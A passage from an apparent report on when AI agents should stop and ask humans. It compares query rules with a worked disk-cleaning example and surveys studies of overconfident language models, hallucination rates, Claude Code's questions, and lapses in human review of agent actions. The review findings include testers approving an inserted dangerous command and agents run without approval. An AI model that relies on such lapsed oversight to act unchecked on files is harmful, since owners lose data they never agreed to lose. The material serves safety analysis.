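The check also works when the posterior is confident. If the coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000 flips, the odds are about 11 million to 1 in favour of the 60 percent hypothesis over the 40 percent one. But a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads would land heads 520 times or fewer in less than one in a million such experiments.

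The agent doesn't need to think of the right hypothesis first in either case. Gelman and Shalizi give an example from Gelman's research with Gary King on the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. Gelman and King began with the usual assumption that redrawing shifts the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. Before they had formulated a better model, they plotted the data and saw that the fitted lines had the wrong slopes. They then found that redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party had been ahead. Drug regulators face a similar risk of overconfident models, and *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends posterior predictive checks as one safeguard.

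Gelman and Shalizi argue that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct. This is their answer to an orthodox Bayesian who might object that anyone willing to consider another model should have given it some probability from the start. They also reject a "none of the above" hypothesis as a simple fix, because even if someone could specify its predictions, adding it could substantially change the other probabilities. The designer who had to invent the consequences of the catch-all hypothesis had the same problem.

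*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) borrows a distinction between an "overconfident" Bayesian, who relies entirely on the probabilities of the models, and a "humble" one, who also questions the models. In the paper's example, one model contains every coin biased towards heads and the other contains every coin biased towards tails. If the coin is fair, the probability of the first model can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. But a humble Bayesian who also plots the probability of each possible bias will see the probability concentrate on biases near one half, which suggests that neither model is right.

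### What a check can miss

A check may need a lot of data to reveal an error. Suppose the fitted rate is 0.0005 but the true rate is 0.002, so a question is worth 2 and the agent should ask. In 1,000 folders, the fitted rate predicts an average of 0.5 needed ones, and a typical sample contains 2. At the fitted rate, 2 or more would turn up 9 percent of the time, which is weak evidence of an error. In 10,000 folders, a typical sample contains 20, and at the fitted rate 20 or more would turn up less than once in a million samples. By then the agent may have wrongly deleted 20 folders. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too weak in general and how to strengthen them.

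The result also depends on which statistic the agent checks. In the audit example, three errors in 3,000 deleted folders matched an overall rate of 1 in 1,000, and the blind spot showed only when the auditor sorted the folders by kind. An agent that checks only its total number of errors would miss such a pattern. Gelman and Shalizi accept that passing a check is good evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the relevant way. They add that no model is beyond criticism, even if it passes every possible check.

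A stricter threshold can't solve both problems. With enough data, some check will reject almost any model, because almost every model is slightly wrong. Gelman and Shalizi therefore look for errors that would invalidate the conclusions they want to draw. An agent that asked about every detectable misfit would eventually ask all the time, including about errors that don't affect whether it should delete a folder.

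Finally, the check uses only the data the agent has. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to agents whose actions affect what they observe. For such agents, the best-fitting hypotheses depend on the actions they take. If the disk-cleaning agent always deletes and never hears from owners, its observations perfectly fit any hypothesis about what fraction of folders are needed. Neither the simulated data nor the real data contains complaints, so no test statistic can distinguish them.

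### When no hypothesis explains a person's behavior

A robot can run a similar check on what people do. Andreea Bobu and co-authors point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that tracking uncertainty doesn't help if every hypothesis is wrong, because the robot considers only which of them is right. Their robot also estimates a number β, which measures how well its hypotheses explain a person. It assumes that

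P(action | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C(action, θ))

where C is the cost of the action to a person with preferences θ. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best action for those preferences. Most earlier methods fixed β in advance. This robot infers β and θ together. If the most likely β is low for every θ, the robot can stop and ask her what she wants.

In their example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. It can represent three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. When a perfect demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot inferred the right preference and the highest β. When a real person demonstrated the same preference less exactly, it inferred the right preference with a lower β. Another demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a concern the robot could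 not represent. Its beliefs then spread almost evenly over all the preferences, at the lowest values of β.

Suppose all the disk-cleaning agent's hypotheses imply that the owner is better off by 1 if a certain folder stays deleted. By the formula, she would restore it about 5 percent of the time at β = 3 and half the time at β = 0. Restoring five such folders in a row is therefore about 130,000 times more likely at β = 0 than at β = 3. The agent would get the same result if she restored folders at random, but in both cases it has good reason to ask her.

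The agent's response to a low β matters as much as the estimate itself. Bobu and co-authors suggest that a robot working close to a person might ignore corrections it can't explain and continue its task. A disk-cleaning agent that did this would keep deleting folders she had restored. The method also depends on her response, so it can't detect an error before she notices the first missing folder.

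### Several models with the same blind spot

Another common trigger is disagreement among several trained models, where the agent asks when their answers differ. This works well if the models make independent mistakes. If each of five models misclassifies 10 percent of needed folders as disposable, and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong about only one needed folder in 100,000.

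But suppose all five judge folders by name, and 1 percent of needed folders have names that look like build output. All five are then wrong about at least one needed folder in 100, a thousand times more often, and they agree on those folders. Adding more models that judge by name wouldn't change this.

Within a single Bayesian agent, disagreement among hypotheses can also disappear while the error remains. After 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent gives the 40 percent hypothesis almost no weight, so hardly any disagreement is left to prompt a question. In the folder example, deletion looked better than asking under both rates, so the hypotheses never disagreed about what to do.

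### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

The remaining trigger is a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. Usually the designer can train it only on familiar inputs, because she doesn't have examples of what she failed to anticipate. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) works out when a detector can be learned this way. The paper calls detection learnable if some method's error approaches the best achievable as it trains on more examples of familiar inputs, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

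Detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, for much the same reason as in the argument about look-alike worlds. Suppose disposable build folders and folders with theses look identical, and the detector flags a share *a* of them. If 10 percent of the folders it checks contain theses, the best policy is to flag none. If 90 percent do, the best policy is to flag all of them. Each policy has an error rate of 10 percent. But the detector trained only on disposable folders, so its training data were the same in both cases, and so is *a*. Whatever *a* is, the detector's error rates in the two cases average 50 percent.

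*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that ruling out overlap is not enough either, even for detectors that can draw any boundary and use as many examples as they need. Infinitely many arrangements of familiar and unfamiliar inputs fit any finite sample, so the detector can't distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one that is missing from the sample. The table combines results from the two papers.

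| What the designer can assume | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap, and the number of possible inputs is finite | Yes, with a large enough model |
| A gap of more than a known distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the probability of either kind varies smoothly, within a known limit | Yes |

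In the last two rows, the designer can say in advance how many examples are enough only if the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size.

Garov and Chaudhuri's basic method accepts an input only if no arrangement consistent with the examples would make it unfamiliar. When the gap is known, the method accepts every input within that distance of some example and flags the rest, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent asks about inputs far from its record. The method can need too many examples. If each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the gap is 0.01 in at least one feature, 100 intervals cover one feature, but covering five features takes 10 billion boxes, and the method needs examples from most of the boxes where familiar inputs occur.

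Fang and colleagues distinguish far cases, such as photographs of textures given to a model trained on handwritten digits, from near ones, such as new kinds of everyday object given to a model trained on ten others. Their theory supports detection in far cases under suitable conditions, but in near cases the familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. They conclude that designers shouldn't expect one detector to work in every case. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for a measure that depends only on whether a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, so choosing a better threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

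### What each side concedes

Defenders of self-assessed triggers can reply that the impossibility results cover worse cases than agents usually meet. A real folder has dates, file types, contents and a history of use, and a thesis will usually differ from compiler output in some of these. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work reasonably well because real data have helpful properties. Self-assessed triggers can also be much faster than audits. If the agent reads requests to restore folders, 20 deletions and 4 losses are more than enough to show that its model is wrong. If each decision instead has a 1 percent chance of being audited, the agent must make about 1,500 decisions, about 300 of them wrong, before there is a 95 percent chance that an audit has found even one error.

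People who think an agent's own signals can reveal an error its hypotheses leave out have to concede that those signals won't help when the thesis looks exactly like compiler output. They also have to concede that complaints at the help desk won't alert the agent unless someone else arranges for it to read them.

Defenders of outside triggers reply that the agent can't tell which row of the first table its errors belong in. It will find no misfit if its model is right, but also if the evidence against its model is in messages it never opens. A long run of successful checks is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has confirmed that errors would show up in the agent's data. A random audit doesn't depend on errors showing up there, as long as the auditor can recognise them.

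In return, they have to concede that audits are a slow and expensive way to find errors the agent's own records already reveal. Audits also can't guarantee saving the first thesis, since a random audit of 1 percent of deletions will probably miss it. To protect it reliably, the designer has to make deletions reversible or have the agent ask about every folder that looks like the thesis folder.

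## What tests of language models and trained agents show

Researchers have measured how often an agent's own signals miss its errors, mostly in language models and in smaller agents trained to play games or move objects. The results concern two kinds of failure. In a calibration failure, the system can produce the right answer but gives it too little probability, as the disk-cleaning agent does with p at 0.0001. More training can often reduce such errors. In the other kind, the right answer is missing from the possibilities the system considers. Better probabilities would not help an agent that recognises only caches, build leftovers and duplicates.

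Unknown unknowns are harder to identify in a language model, because it gives at least a little probability to every string of words. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts false answers by whether the model can give the correct answer as well as by how certain it is. If a model consistently fails to give the correct answer when asked directly, *HACK* classes it as lacking the knowledge. This is the nearest counterpart to an unknown unknown, although the model may still represent the answer in some form.

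### Certain and wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for false answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it can answer correctly. They worked as follows:

1. They put general-knowledge questions to each model directly, several times over, and kept those it consistently answered correctly.
2. They asked the same questions again after a short introduction. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a hard test on which a guess is better than a blank.
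3. They collected the false answers and measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word or word fragment of the answer, its lead over the next most likely one, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly.
4. They set a threshold for certainty at the level that best separated false answers from correct ones.

Between 10 and 40 percent of the false answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, the introduction and the measure. An agent that asked for help only below the threshold would have given all of these answers without asking. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but it would also flag more correct answers, because the models gave many correct answers with low certainty.

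How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent treats the probability it assigns to its answer as its chance of being right. At the folder's usual payoffs, it would ask unless it was more than 99.9 percent sure that the folder was disposable. If a wrongful deletion lost only 10, the agent would stop asking at 90 percent. In the version with the child, about a fifth of the false answers from Mistral-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, had a probability of 90 percent or more. At the lower stakes, the agent would calculate that it would gain nothing by asking about any of these.

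A model that is certain and wrong about a question in one setting is also more likely to be certain and wrong about it in another. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions that produced high-certainty errors under both introductions by the number that produced them under at least one. For Mistral-Instruct on one set of questions, this overlap was 36 percent, compared with 8 percent for random selections of the model's false answers.

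These are calibration failures, because each model had already shown that it could answer correctly. One possible check that doesn't rely on the model's certainty is to ask it the bare question as well and compare the two answers. Because of how Simhi and colleagues selected their cases, this comparison would expose nearly all of these errors. It would not catch an error that the model repeats however the question is worded.

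The study tested only models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it used introductions chosen partly because they produced errors. Its percentages are shares of the false answers, so they don't show how often a model is certain and wrong overall. Size alone did not solve the problem, since the largest model's false answers were about as certain as those of a model a third of its size, and sometimes slightly more so.

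### Guessing instead of declining

For current models, the best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems independently. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer or decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

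It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The figures below for the two OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
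| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% |

The last figure follows from two other scores. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model on the benchmark's page, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of the questions, out of the 32 percent it did not get right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 percent correctly and 5 percent incorrectly. Carbon declined to answer far more often than Fable, and its net score of 54 was the highest.

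The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. With the folder's payoffs of 10 and −1000, it should answer only when it is more than 99 percent sure. On 100 questions with those payoffs, Carbon would lose about 4,000 and Fable 5.1 about 21,000, while a model that declined every question would lose nothing. The models were not told that the stakes were this high, and they might decline more often if they were.

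A model with a high hallucination rate answers when it would do better to decline, but it isn't necessarily confident in its wrong answers. It may be guessing and giving its guesses a low probability, which an agent built on the model could use to decide when to ask. The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are more troublesome because the probability is misleading too.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the test and on what it counts. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent and, later the same day, 2 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51 percent. The denominator matters even on a single test. Carbon's wrong answers make up 11 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly but about 5 percent of all questions.

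### What training changes

The 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra was down from 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (Both figures predate the current version of the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.) Accuracy rose only modestly, which suggests that developers can change how readily a model guesses without first teaching it more facts. Similarly, further training greatly reduced how often Wang and colleagues' robot had to ask for help.

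Training can also make calibration worse. Simhi and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. With the child's introduction, the original Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 50 percent to about a fifth of its false answers. The tuned version assigned at least 90 percent to about a fifth of its false answers.

In all of these cases, someone already had the right answers to train or test against. A designer who has never thought of theses in build folders has no such examples to give the agent. Training on the folders she does have may make the agent's probabilities match how often owners need those folders, without making it any more likely to consider that a build folder could contain a thesis.

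### When a coding agent stops to ask

Question-answering tests don't show what agents do during real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It analyzes turns, each of which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. At every level of complexity, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

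| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
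| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The reasons in the left column are mostly uncertainties Claude knows it has, such as a choice between two approaches or a missing password. The most common reason in the right column is that the user supplied something Claude had not stopped to ask for. Some of these interruptions probably corrected confident mistakes, but in others Claude might have asked a moment later.

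An interruption is an outside trigger, but it depends on someone watching. New users interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Users also let Claude run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions at first and in more than 40 percent after 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets both changes as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something looks wrong. That works if the user can see the mistake in time. A user who sees Claude delete a build folder has no reason to object unless they remember what was in it.

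Among other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. If the pattern in Claude Code also holds for these agents, they rely more on their own judgment of when to ask as the work gets harder. About 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in Anthropic's sample, or 0.8 percent, looked irreversible.

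Anthropic takes the increase in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". It also warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect the rates. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking them by hand. More fundamentally, a count of questions leaves out those an agent should have asked but didn't. To estimate how many there were, someone would have to check a random sample of the turns in which Claude continued without asking.

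### An agent that calculates what to ask

Choosing questions by explicit calculation has worked very well in a setting where the agent's list of possibilities always includes the truth. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted Battleship for two players. A Captain has up to 40 shots and 15 questions to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board. A Spotter, who can see the board, answers the questions yes or no.

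Their program keeps a weighted sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen. A language model proposes questions, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain. If p is the share of the weight on boards for which the true answer is yes, and ε is the chance that the Spotter answers wrongly, the gain in bits is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability x. Grand and colleagues set ε at 0.1, which makes the Spotter as reliable as the colleague in the folder example. The gain is then largest, at 0.531 bits, when yes and no are equally likely.

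Information gain doesn't depend on what the Captain will do with the answer, so the Captain uses a second rule to decide whether to ask at all. The Captain asks if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer exceeds the chance of a hit now. Suppose the best shot has a 40 percent chance. The Captain asks if the answer would raise this to 43 percent on average, and shoots if it would raise it only to 42. This rule is VOI measured in hits, with the later chance reduced by 5 percent as a penalty for asking.

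The table gives targeting scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reward both hitting the ships and not wasting shots.

| Language model | Alone | With calculated questions, shots and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | not tested, because of the expense |

With the full method, the two weaker models beat human players in about 82 percent of comparisons on the same boards and beat GPT-5 in 67 percent. Llama-4-Scout did this at about 1 percent of GPT-5's price. Choosing better questions nearly eliminated those that could reveal nothing, which had made up 18.5 percent of Llama-4-Scout's questions, but by itself it raised the targeting scores by less than 0.03. Most of the improvement came when the program also used the answers to choose the shots. GPT-5 gained little from calculated questions or shots, so the method may help stronger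 models less.

Suppose the program can generate only straight ships, but the real board has a bent one. No board in the sample has a bent ship, so for the question "Is any ship bent?", p is 0 and the gain is H(0.1) − H(0.1), which is 0. If the Captain asked anyway and the Spotter said yes, the program would multiply every board's weight by 0.1, because the correct answer is no on every sampled board. The relative weights would stay the same, so the Captain would learn nothing. The agent with p at 0.0001 explained away the colleague's warning in much the same way.

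Grand and colleagues did not test such a case. They note that the method needs a program to generate possible worlds, which they could write by hand for Battleship but an agent might have to learn elsewhere. They repeated the test on the game Guess Who?, where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62 to 90 percent, but there too the player knows all the candidates. These results are good evidence that a calculated rule works when the hypotheses are right, but they don't show how it handles an unknown unknown. The same caution applies to any VOI agent tested only on problems whose possible answers its designers listed in advance.

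Grand and colleagues also tested how well language models answer questions, which matters if an agent consults another model instead of a person. They gave 15 models questions from human games, and accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 92.8 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for people. GPT-4o was right on 73 percent of simple questions but only 60 percent of those that depended on context, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" By the formula, if "yes" and "no" answers are equally likely to be wrong, the best possible question is worth about 0.16 bits at 73 percent accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60 percent. A Captain that assumed 90 percent accuracy would greatly overvalue such answers. Letting the models write short programs to work out their answers raised average accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points.

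### Comparing triggers when conditions change

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested different triggers for handing control to an expert when an agent faces conditions its training did not cover. They trained the agent on one version of a task and tested it on another, with a larger maze, harder levels or blocks of new colours. An expert that performs well on the new version can take over at any step, and the agent can later take control back. The agent never meets the expert during training, so it must decide in advance what counts as a reason to hand over.

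There were 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Danesh and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each step of help and averaged the results over several sizes of penalty. They compared three kinds of trigger:

- Confidence: the agent hands over when a score based on the probabilities of its possible actions is too low. There were five such scores.
- Novelty: a detector called Deep SVDD learns a region that contains the training inputs, and the agent hands over when an input falls outside it.
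- Chance: the agent hands over at random with a fixed probability.

Each trigger needs a setting, such as a threshold or a probability, and Danesh and colleagues could not use the true test conditions to choose it. They simulated those conditions by training a deliberately weak novice on only a few of the training tasks and having the original novice act as the expert. They then chose the setting that worked best for this pair.

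No method did best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking was among the more successful methods, and it beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Confidence did significantly better than novelty detection in 10 environments. In 5, the best choice was a rule with no setting to tune, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a fair coin.

This challenges the expectation that an agent's confidence will reveal when it needs help, but it doesn't mean that asking at random is as good as using information about when to ask. The random agent asked at a rate chosen through simulation, and knowing that rate is itself valuable. If a novice does badly almost everywhere in a new environment, the amount of help matters more than the timing, and asking at a well-chosen rate will work nearly as well as using a good detector.

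Danesh and colleagues also trained policies in the test environment itself, with the expert present, to decide when to hand over control. In 10 of the 19 environments, these policies did substantially better than the best ordinary trigger, which shows that better timing was possible. Policies that used the agent's raw observations usually did better than those that used only its internal signals. The observations in these environments therefore contained evidence of when help was worth having that the novice's confidence did not capture. In the case of two look-alike worlds, by contrast, no trigger based on observations could succeed.

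Danesh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary triggers are too simple and that researchers should search a richer range of policies. That may be right, but the better policies had also learned from the expert's performance under the new conditions. An agent that has seen only its training tasks can't do that, however flexible its trigger. The comparison doesn't show whether the richer range of policies or this experience explains the better results. If experience was the main advantage, something other than the agent's own signals would have to prompt some questions before those signals became useful.

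The benchmark has other limits. The experts were programs, which, unlike people, don't get tired or make mistakes, and each step of help carried a fixed penalty. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak novice, and their simulation works only if the designer knows roughly how badly the agent will do under the new conditions. The scores are also averages over many steps, which can hide a rare disaster. If one folder in a thousand contains a thesis, an agent that asks about a random tenth of all folders might have a respectable average on a scale like this one and still delete nine theses out of ten.

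## What each rule costs in unnecessary questions

An average score can hide a rare disaster, so a fair comparison of the query rules has to count questions and wrongful deletions separately. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent handles 100,000 folders and puts p at 0.0001 for each. That estimate is correct for 99,000 of them. The other 1,000 are in a blind spot where owners need one folder in five. If the agent deletes everything, it deletes about 200 needed folders in the blind spot and about 10 outside it.

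An agent that follows the ordinary VOI rule never asks and loses about 210,000, at 1000 per wrongful deletion. An agent that asks every time makes no wrongful deletions but loses 100,000 from asking, so it does better by about 110,000. However, 99,790 of its questions are unnecessary, because it would have deleted those folders anyway.

An agent that somehow knew where its blind spot was would ask 1,000 questions, make about 10 wrongful deletions elsewhere and lose about 11,000 in total. That total is a useful target for the other rules.

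### When asking every time pays

Let b be the share of folders in the blind spot. The expected loss per folder from deleting without asking is

1000 · (0.2b + 0.0001(1 − b)) = 0.1 + 199.9b

Each question lowers the payoff by 1, so asking every time is worthwhile only if b exceeds 0.9/199.9, or about 0.45 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
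| As above | 0.45% |
| Owners need half the folders in the blind spot | 0.18% |
| Owners need one in twenty | 1.8% |
| A wrongful deletion loses 100 | 5.0% |
| A question costs 5 | 2.5% |
| A question costs 0.1 | 0% |

If only 0.1 percent of the folders were in the blind spot, asking every time would cost 100,000 to prevent about 30 wrongful deletions, a net loss of 70,000. The agent can't tell which case it is in, because p is 0.0001 both inside and outside the blind spot. Its designer can roughly estimate the blind spot's share from random audits. At the break-even share, 5,000 audits would find about five needed folders on average, and ten or more only about 3 percent of the time. At a share of 1 percent, ten is a typical result.

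### The other rules on the same folders

The agent's p and the payoffs are the same for every folder, so a rule that uses nothing else can't single out the blind spot. With minimax regret, the agent asks about every folder. With contamination, it asks about every folder if ε is above 0.0009 and about none if ε is lower. A Kullback-Leibler ball works the same way, with the threshold at a radius of 0.0014 nats. These rules protect the agent only by making it ask about every folder, so they beat plain VOI only when the blind spot is above the break-even share.

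Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can do much worse. If β is below 0.9999, it deletes everything. At 0.9999 it plans to leave every folder alone and defers to its mentor about 500 times. It makes no wrongful deletions, but it forgoes a gain of 10 on almost every disposable folder, which adds up to about 993,000. (This treats each folder as a fresh problem. The agent would do better once its mentor's choices had taught it that most folders are disposable.)

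An agent that asks by distance can tell the two kinds of folder apart because it compares their features. It would ask up to 17,000 questions in this stream if it compared folders on one feature, and up to 42,000 if it used two. These figures use the rates that Plaut and colleagues proved, leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent prevents nearly all the wrongful deletions if the feature distinguishes needed folders from disposable ones, but its questions are no better than random ones if the feature is irrelevant.

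A random audit of 5 percent covers 5,000 folders and directly prevents about 10 wrongful deletions, which only just justifies the effort. Its main benefit is that about 50 of the audited folders come from the blind spot, and owners need about 10 of those. If they all come from one program and the auditor notices this at the third error, about 30,000 folders into the stream, she can have the agent ask about every later folder from that program. If she instead audits the first 5,000 folders, she finds the pattern before the agent deletes anything on its own.

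| Rule | Questions | Wrongful deletions prevented | Total loss | What someone must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VOI | 0 | 0 | 210,000 | The true rates |
| Always ask | 100,000 | 210 | 100,000 | That the blind spot exceeds 0.45% of decisions |
| Minimax regret | 100,000 | 210 | 100,000 | The payoffs, and a list of states that includes "needed" |
| Contamination, ε = 0.002 | 100,000 | 210 | 100,000 | The same, plus how often the model may be completely wrong |
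| Pessimism, β = 0.9999 | 500 | 210 | 993,000 | A harmful model to include, and how unlikely the agent thinks it is |
| Distance, relevant feature | 17,000 | nearly 210 | 17,000 | Which feature matters to owners |
| Distance, irrelevant feature | 17,000 | 35 | 191,000 | The same, but the designer got it wrong |
| 5% audit, no follow-up | 5,000 | 10 | 204,000 | How to recognise a mistake |
| 5% audit, follow-up after the third error | 5,700 | 143 | 72,000 | The same, plus which features to sort errors by |
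| Audit of the first 5,000, then follow-up | 6,000 | 200 | 15,000 | The same, plus that the blind spot is there from the start |

Audits with follow-up do well here partly because the blind spot in this example is a single kind of folder with a high error rate. If the same 200 needed folders were scattered among a hundred kinds, ten errors would show no pattern, and the auditor would do no better than in the audit without follow-up.

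### What a question costs the person answering

The comparison so far assumes that every question takes the same effort and that the owner answers the last one as carefully as the first. At ten seconds each, 100,000 questions would take the owner about 280 hours.

Interruptions can also increase stress and frustration. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer office emails, with a supervisor interrupting them about every two minutes in some rounds. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, people finished the interrupted rounds in about 20 minutes, compared with 23 for the uninterrupted one, and made no more errors. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose.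 Most of the participants were students, and the study doesn't show how they would have coped with a whole day of interruptions.

Programming may be harder to resume than email. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on architecture or security. So the same question about a folder could delay its owner several times longer at one moment than at another.

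The cost also rises when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search records for missing information, ask a manager or continue with other work. Suppose the manager is free half the time and two agents are waiting for answers. Each period of delay costs 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The manager should answer the more urgent question first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2 that neither agent would count if it considered only its own task. In simulations, a policy that accounted for such delays cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. But each agent in the model already knows that something is missing, so the model doesn't cover unknown unknowns.

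### How carefully people review

If the owner notices only a fraction r of the needed folders and approves deleting the rest, asking every time prevents 210r wrongful deletions. At a cost of 100,000, asking every time is worthwhile only if r is above about 48 percent.

People reviewing AI agents can fall far below that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If an owner caught 5 percent of needed folders, asking every time would lose about 299,000, which is worse than never asking.

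Those rates may be too pessimistic for the folder. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project to lose, while the folder's owner probably remembers writing a thesis. Anthropic was also testing a feature meant to replace these prompts. But in ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Evidence from medicine suggests that repetition makes people ignore prompts more than workload does. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who had received more than a million computer reminders. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the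 share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The study didn't assign clinicians to different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect. Still, asking about every folder would produce very repetitive prompts, since only one answer in 476 would change what the agent does.

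If an agent asks every time, people may also stop reviewing its actions and let it run without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

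### Task success and the number of questions

Several recent studies have measured how much an agent's work improves as it asks more questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited eight language models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. Its measure of user attention adds 1 for each question, plus up to 1 if the question is hard to read and up to 1 if it was not worth asking.

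| Limit | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 80% |

After three questions, each unit of attention earned about half as much as the average unit. An agent that compared its own estimate of a question's value with a threshold did not reduce the amount of attention used. In a follow-up with three models under the same limits, that agent chose less valuable questions than an agent without this calculation and earned 4.6 fewer points out of 100 for the same attention.

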